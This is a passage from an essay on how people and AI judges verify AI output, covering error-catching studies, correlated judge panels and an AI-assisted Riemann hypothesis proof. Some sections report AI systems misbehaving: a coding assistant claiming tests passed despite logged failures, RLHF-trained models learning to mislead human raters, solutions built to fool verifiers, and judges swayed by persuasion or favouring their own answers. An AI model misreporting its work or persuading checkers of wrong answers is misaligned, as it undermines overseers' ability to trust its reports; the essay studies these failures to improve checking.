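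The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model free to disagree might have helped people more. The participants were also members of the public with little reason to care about the answers, and those given an AI explanation could not open the article.

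Experienced people miss errors too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The analysis covers 26 scores that the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

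The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. Larger alterations were easier to notice. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. Scores for teaching are partly a matter of opinion, so experts might do better at catching plain factual errors.

### What a second reviewer adds

These rates show how much a review improves what the user ends up with. Suppose 10% of an AI system's reports are wrong, and a reviewer catches 44% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the reviewer accepts 56 of the 100 wrong ones and 810 of the 900 right ones. That makes 866 accepted reports, of which 6.5% are still wrong. In general, if a fraction p of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches a fraction d of these and rejects a fraction f of the right ones,

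share of accepted outputs that are wrong = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

At the rates from the CSIRO experiment, the share would be 3.1% for reviewers with the full article, 2.5% for those with retrieved paragraphs and 6.3% for those with an AI explanation.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates reads the 866 accepted reports and makes mistakes independently of the first. This reviewer accepts about 31 wrong reports and 729 right ones, so 4.1% of the reports that both reviewers accept are wrong. The two reviewers together have rejected 171 right reports to catch about 69 wrong ones.

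Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Suppose 28 of the 100 wrong reports contain errors that no reviewer would notice, and each reviewer catches 61% of the other 72, so that one reviewer still catches 44. After the second review, 39 wrong reports remain instead of 31, and 5.1% of the accepted reports are wrong. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses every error that the first one missed but still rejects a tenth of the remaining good reports. The share of accepted reports that are wrong is then 7.1%, which is higher than after the first review alone.

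Reviewers may also catch fewer errors in ordinary work than in an experiment full of planted ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram tool that got 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams wrong. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. People may also check less when they see few errors. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they had stopped checking after a long run of good answers.

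### What AI judges and critics do

AI models now do much of this reading. A model acting as a judge receives a request and an answer, sometimes with a reference answer or a marking scheme, and returns a score. If it receives two answers, it picks the one it rates higher. A critic returns a list of flaws, and a verifier decides whether to accept the output. The same model can do all of these jobs if given different instructions.

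Checking is easiest when the model also receives the evidence. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, give the example of a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when its log records two failures. Their verifier, a small model with two billion parameters, receives the log and the report and lists the passages that the log does not support. On 2,015 reports from coding agents, it flagged 78% of the flawed ones and 9% of the sound ones. If 10% of reports were flawed, about 2.6% of the reports it accepted would be flawed. That is better than the teaching experts' 6.5%, but comparing a report with a log is a much narrower task than judging a teaching video.

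A mathematical proof in ordinary prose is harder to check, because the model has to follow the argument. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two people graded each flawed solution from 0 to 7, and their grades were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the human grades as well as the two people agreed with each other.

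Ospanov and colleagues had a model defend every possible grade, from 0 to 7, and then rate how fair each defence was. This reduced the grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier method, probably because the model had to consider the case for a low grade even when its first impression was good.

An AI model can also write a program that does the checking. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks, then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden examples of good and bad work. The checkers were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, and most of the false rejections analysed came from checkers that accepted no solution at all. The models had either tested these checkers on solutions that contained the same misunderstanding, or never confirmed that any correct solution would pass. A user can catch a checker that rejects everything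 by running it on one piece of work known to be good.

### AI critics of scientific papers

Peer review, in which researchers criticise a paper before publication, allows a direct comparison between AI critics and people. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard, however, because they often disagree. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice sent some submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

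Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated person, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made.

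Kim and colleagues limited the AI models to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained about nine on average. This limit favoured the models in the comparison because they could leave out their weaker points. The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses in the models that the human reviewers did not share. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, and treating minor issues as serious.

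AI critics can help when human reviewers lack a particular piece of knowledge. In the EduPanel study, one video placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge flagged the mistake.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested 12 AI reviewers by planting 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to percentages that added up to more than 100 and citations that reversed another paper's conclusion. The best of the 12 found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. On clean copies, most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%.

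Instructions and tools made a large difference. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the errors when simply asked for a referee's report, 53% with detailed instructions, and 61% when it could also run code and fetch other papers. Errors in citations were the hardest to find. A system that always retrieved and read the cited papers caught 47% of these in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned more of that literature.

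Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, at about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which are harder to notice than mistakes on the page because the checker has to know what should have been there. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't tell whether the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

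Litvak did not measure false alarms. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments in total, about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates or fair criticisms of the original papers, but someone would have to sort through them to find the 93 planted errors. The models in all these studies are older than the best ones now available, which probably find more errors.

### When AI judges make the same mistakes

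One way to try to improve on a single AI judge is to ask several and take the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

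The majority verdict of the nine models was correct 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model, at 71.8%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been correct about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent mistakes would produce less than one such pair.

A standard formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into a number of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

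effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human raters were much more independent, with 5.8 effective votes on the same task. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' "mistakes" are defensible readings. Even so, agreement among nine models is much weaker evidence than it looks, since they were wrong 9% of the time when all nine agreed.

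When several models check the same output, it helps if they come from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges of product descriptions, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. For grading mathematical proofs, however, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that combining models was mostly no better than using the strongest one alone.

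This seems to conflict with Litvak's result, in which combining the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but Litvak pooled the systems' findings instead of taking a vote. A pooled list includes an error if even one critic notices it, whereas a majority verdict is right only if most of the judges are. Pooling also produces a longer list to check, so it works best when each reported flaw is quick to confirm, as Christiano argued flaws usually are.

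Neither method helps with errors that every model misses. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well AI models recognise fabricated references, found 30 that two different models both missed. Looking up each reference in a database is a better check because it does not depend on what the models know.

Models also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models answered medical questions and then ranked one another's answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, even when its source is hidden.

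Some apparent favouritism may arise because a model that gets a hard question wrong may find any plausible wrong answer convincing, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers one from a similar model, and treating only the difference as bias towards itself. Either way, a different model, preferably from another developer, is a better choice for a second opinion on an AI system's answer.

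### Answers that persuade

Any judge, human or AI, can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, and training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained a model with a reward that imperfectly tracked whether its answers were right. The model learned to exploit people's weaknesses to persuade them even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, its explanations were less convincing, so people often said they were unsure.

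In the same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. They rewarded it for solutions to school mathematics problems that were correct and that a much smaller model could verify. People who checked these solutions under time pressure became more accurate as training went on. The researchers also trained a version to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, and those fooled people more often too.

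Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in AI judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive language in a solution to a mathematics problem raises the score an AI judge gives it without making it more correct. Plausible explanations can also mislead AI models that judge answers about images. Raters in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) scored such explanations for appeals to authority, flattery and other rhetoric, but these scores did not predict how much an explanation misled the judge, so removing the rhetoric would not be enough to prevent this. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes other known biases, which involve the order in which a judge sees the answers and how long they are. A user can at least test for order bias by swapping the answers and asking again.

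### Recognising an answer and producing one

The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) questions the point of asking an AI model to check someone else's answer to a question the model could not answer itself. The objection concerns tasks such as translation, where the post considers checking nearly as hard as doing the work. In such cases, the post calls it circular to use a second model to verify the first.

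There is evidence that models can recognise facts they cannot recall, much as people may recognise a name they couldn't have come up with. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. During training they asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, the models largely lost the ability to name the cure but were still fairly good at recognising it.

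The same pattern appeared in leading commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked them about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers since 2002. When a fact had very little coverage, the models could neither give the answer nor recognise it. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise the answer but not give it, and with plenty they could do both. An AI fact-checker is therefore most useful for moderately obscure facts, and of little use for the most obscure ones unless it can look them up.

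The models also accepted outdated facts. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both the old and the new. A model asked to check a report could therefore miss that it names a company's former chief executive as the current one. It may be safer to ask the model who runs the company and compare its answer with the report, or to give it a current source.

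This advantage in recognising facts does not necessarily extend to other kinds of work. Davidson and colleagues distinguish it from the computational gap, as with factoring a large number, and from the aesthetic gap, as when someone recognises great prose but cannot write it. The circularity objection is strongest where none of these gaps exists. Even there, a second model can catch some errors if it makes different mistakes from the first.

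### Making output easier to check

Many AI products remind users that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers and found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings help. In one experiment, such a warning made no difference to how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. People in Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked being told again that AI makes mistakes but liked advice to verify the results, and some asked how to do it.

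Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which many studies conflate. A warning may make someone doubt an answer without giving them a practical way to check it. Links to sources make checking easier, and in the reviewed experiments people with sources relied less on wrong answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

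The link should lead to the relevant passage. In the CSIRO experiment, people with retrieved paragraphs took less time than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors. But a few paragraphs may not be enough to check a summary that draws on the whole article, and people with the full article tended to be the most accurate on such answers. A good design would therefore show the passage first and let the reader open the whole source.

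Previews are useful for more than apps. Someone who asked for a kitchen design can open the doors in a 3D model and see whether the oven blocks the fridge. Someone who asked for a sales forecast can change the price in the spreadsheet and see whether the result moves in a sensible direction. Like other tests, a preview can miss problems. For example, the kitchen model will not show whether the wall can hold the cupboards.

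Long reports are easier to check in pieces. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems set out their reasoning as separate claims, each with its evidence, the conditions under which it holds and a record of who has checked it. A senior engineer could then approve one piece of advice about software design, and later users would see that approval instead of repeating the work. The proposal is untested, and the records would need a way to expire when the facts change.

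Splitting a report into claims also shows how hard it is to get everything right. If a report makes 40 claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Few users have time to check 40 claims, but most decisions depend on only a few of them. Someone choosing a supplier might check the price, delivery date and cancellation terms, and skip the company's history.

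Even if every claim in a report checks out, the conclusion may not follow from them, and the report may have left something out. A supplier report can omit a pending lawsuit even if every sentence in it is true. The user can guard against omissions by listing the topics the report needs to cover before reading it, because gaps are much easier to overlook after reading a fluent account of other topics.

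## Relying on verified output that nobody understands

An output can succeed before anyone can explain why. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals almost never played at that stage. One commentator thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo itself calculated that a human player would choose it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later saw how the stone had supported others across the board.

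Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. The proof was similarly surprising, but the evidence for it was much stronger, because several programs had checked every step within a day. AlphaGo's win was only a rough check on Move 37, since players often win in spite of a mistake.

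People can also understand a wrong argument and believe it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. His method was to remove one country, colour the rest and put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping pairs of colours along chains of countries. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which two of the swaps interfere, so that Kempe's method gives neighbouring countries the same colour. The theorem is true, but Kempe's method does not prove it.

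### A proof without a paper

In his four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge writes more about working with Claude than about the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes passages in which Alpöge says that he guided the project to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He singles out one idea for other mathematicians. They have long had a proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version relies on counting roots. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, even if a repeated root counts each time. If one can build a polynomial that has each of N points as a root m times over, then

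N · m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

A larger m gives a tighter limit on N. Differentiating the polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for primes. Ideas from a simpler problem led Alpöge and Claude to look for a similar effect in a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand links for the numbers up to a million.

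Experts could not reconstruct the proof from this description. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Alpöge said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting something so unreadable would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that the length was a joke. He had decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he let the text grow. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

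Other mathematicians were impressed but wanted to understand the proof better. According to Torres, Sutherland called the result "an historic moment", and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

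On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's draft didn't give mathematicians a good reason to believe the hypothesis, but the other proof did, even though nobody could read it.

Work on an explanation began at once. Fukui mentions a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to 13 statements but does not prove them. Three mathematicians also proposed an open collaboration to write a readable proof. Fukui calls what is still missing an "understanding debt". The mathematician Terence Tao argues that mathematics should give more credit for this kind of explanatory work and less for being first. He thinks the most valuable step is to give a result "its right proof rather than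 its first proof".

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians trust a theorem because people have read its proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it, taught it and used it elsewhere. They thought a formal proof that a program is correct would be too long and dull for anyone to do any of this, so it would not deserve the same confidence.

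DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, extend this argument to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Producing a proof now costs almost nothing, but people still have limited time to read. An expert spending 40 hours on each paper would need about 14 working years to read the whole release. They regard proofs that nobody has examined as noise that makes good work harder to find. In their view, a Lean check provides a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

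They also doubt that people will get definitions right without long debate. Euler's formula for a solid with flat faces is

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It took mathematicians about a century of proofs and counterexamples to settle which solids the formula covers.

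Computer-checked proofs have a better record than the 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis suggests. The seL4 proof is far too long for the kind of reading they had in mind, but writing it exposed 144 defects in the operating system. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but Lean's checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month. They blame the false Collatz disproof on blind spots that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared, whereas de Moura traced the two checkers' failures to unrelated bugs.

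Human readers miss errors too, as they did with Kempe's proof. Fukui recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered a false claim in his well-known 1991 paper. He concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

DeMillo and Lipton are more persuasive when they argue that a student cannot learn a technique from a correct but unreadable proof or apply the proof to another problem. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tao has observed some of the consequences. People who get results by prompting an AI system often cannot answer questions about them or give talks. As a result, there are fewer seminars and collaborations, and few newcomers join the field.

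DeMillo and Lipton therefore challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his argument, so he might fail this test with a true theorem. In 1880 Kempe might have passed it with a faulty proof. The test is a good way to find out whether other people can use an argument, but not whether it is correct.

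### Is a computer an authority?

Philosophers had this dispute about the four-colour theorem after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the map would have to contain at least one. The computer then showed that the map could not contain any of them. This took more than a thousand hours of computing, far too much for anyone to repeat by hand.

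Thomas Tymoczko responded in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that a traditional proof is convincing, can be put into formal logic and is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof. People believed it because they had experimental evidence that a machine had run a program correctly. Tymoczko concluded that calling the result a theorem changed what "proof" means.

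Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon. They can check his early proofs. Later he reports results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko saw little difference in form between relying on Simon and relying on a computer.

In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller replied that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. People need it to check whether a proof is correct, and a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added in the same year that a proof with a long hand calculation already relies on evidence that whoever did the arithmetic is reliable. Their point weakens Tymoczko's claim that the four-colour theorem was something new, but it leaves open the possibility that much of mathematics has always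 relied on experience.

Computer checking has also changed since 1979. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for that one proof. Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord pointed out in *Computers, Justification, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2007) that a proof assistant separates finding a proof from checking it, so people need to trust only one small checker, which they can test on many other proofs.

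Tymoczko's view still has defenders. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people insight. By that definition, what Alpöge released is not a proof. But the definition doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less true or give people less reason to believe it, so it matters little to someone who only needs the answer.

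Friedman (2026), a mathematician, takes a position between these in *Human skepticism and formal verification*. He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, in which Lean automates the sceptic's role. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would say that he knows a result only after studying it and convincing himself. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why this is impossible, and a certificate doesn't provide that experience.

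Most people who accept a Lean result have not checked it themselves, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check or write a different checker. Simon's colleagues had no way to test what he told them. Friedman's standard for knowledge would also exclude much of what mathematicians rely on. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee read all of it.

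Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that people already accept this in software. Nobody can explain from a neural network's numbers how it tells a cat from a dog, but people still say that the program works. The case for relying on a checked theorem is stronger, because a theorem has no exceptions, while an image classifier that has passed its tests will still make some mistakes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability".

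### Using a fact without knowing why it is true

The Riemann hypothesis has uses that require only its truth. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for whether an odd number n is prime. The test does a short calculation with a second number, a. A prime passes for every a, while a composite number fails for some a. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, Eric Bach later showed, every composite number fails for some a no larger than

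2(ln n)².

For a 300-digit number, that is about 954,000 values of a, which a computer can try in a reasonable time. Until November 2026, the verdict "prime" depended on an unproved assumption. Alpöge's result covers the generalised hypothesis that the test needs, so a programmer can now rely on the verdict without understanding his argument. The practical gain is small, because computer scientists found a fast method in 2002 that doesn't need the assumption. But DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to say that an unreadable proof is effectively useless.

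### What understanding adds after a check

Understanding can reveal that someone specified the wrong thing. An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, where Lean gave the zeta function a value nobody had chosen. Fukui reports that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the formal statement would have been trivially false if this value had been 0, because s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so s = 1 was not a zero. Noticing the missing exclusion required understanding the statement, but not any proof.

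Software can do some of this work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) suggests changing one condition at a time and running the check again. If the check still passes without a condition that ought to matter, it is probably not checking what the user meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, removing the condition that n is at least 3 should make the proof fail, because 3² + 4² = 5². The paper leaves other decisions to a person, such as whether "the largest value is 0.37" means exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure.

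Understanding also helps people adapt a result, though they can sometimes manage without it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents kept the xv6 proof up to date as the operating system changed, and neither researcher had to work through all of it. Each update had a definite theorem to prove. Finding new uses for an idea is harder. Fukui argues that "methods only travel through minds", which would mean nobody can apply the chain of √X theta lifts to another problem without understanding why it works. The proof's origin suggests that this is too strong, since Claude helped adapt Stepanov's method to the primes. However, a mathematician who understood the earlier work had pointed it in that direction.

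Someone who knows why an output works can predict where it will fail. The function `a + (b - a) / 2` gives the right average whenever a is no larger than b, so tests limited to such inputs would pass without revealing a problem. A programmer who knows that the function relies on b − a not being negative can see that it may fail when a is larger. With unsigned (non-negative) 64-bit integers, a = 5 and b = 3 give about nine quintillion instead of 4.

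People rarely have that kind of understanding of a neural network. KataGo, a successor to AlphaGo, plays Go better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained another program to exploit its weaknesses, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Automated search found this weakness, which nobody had predicted from how KataGo works or from its ordinary games. Once people understood the trick, they could recognise it and try it elsewhere, and an amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

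The remaining reason to want someone to understand verified output is so that they can take responsibility for it. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of his colleagues have signed, told Quanta Magazine that the author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake and could answer questions. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to state how much of it they understand. OpenAI's October papers name only the company as their author. Buzzard reports that three of them, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

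People can take responsibility for things they couldn't have made or explained. A shop owner can launch a checkout function without reading its code if they know what the tests covered, understand the consequences of a failure, and can put right any harm it does. An engineer who has to repair the function during a sale also needs to understand the code.

### Working code and weaker comprehension

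Programmers who let an AI system write their code may not develop the understanding they need to repair it. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, then researchers at Anthropic, published a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write working code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

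The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs when AI-written code goes wrong. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

How much people learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who had it do all the coding finished quickly but learned little. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written, did much better on the quiz. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

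The experiment was small, and because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it does not show what people would have learned over months. It also does not show that the AI group's code was worse. A programmer who will never use the library again may reasonably prefer working code to a better quiz score, but weaker understanding matters more to a team that has to maintain the code.

People's existing skills may also fade. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after AI assistance became routine. If the same happens to people who review AI output, their checks will become less reliable as they depend more on AI.

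### When understanding is the only check

For some requests, nobody can write down a criterion that replaces understanding. If a student asked an AI system to explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, Lean could check a proof and an expert could check each sentence of the explanation, but only the student's own understanding would show whether the explanation worked.

A feeling of understanding is not enough, as Kempe's readers and people misled by AI explanations have found. The student can test their understanding by using the explanation to answer a new question. For example, someone who follows Stepanov's counting argument should be able to work out that if each point is a root only once, the limit becomes N ≤ d and the method loses the advantage of repeated roots. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, similarly recommends isolating a manageable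 piece of a long machine-written proof and working it out again by more familiar methods.

Decisions about values are similar. Suppose a company's board asks an AI system which of two pay schemes is fairer. Software can check the arithmetic and confirm that both schemes are legal, but no test can settle how to weigh seniority against need. The board has to follow the reasons for the recommendation and decide whether it agrees with them. The system's good record on questions with known answers gives the board little reason to accept a recommendation it cannot follow, because the members may not share the values behind it. They can ask for reasons they can judge, and reject the recommendation if the system gives none.
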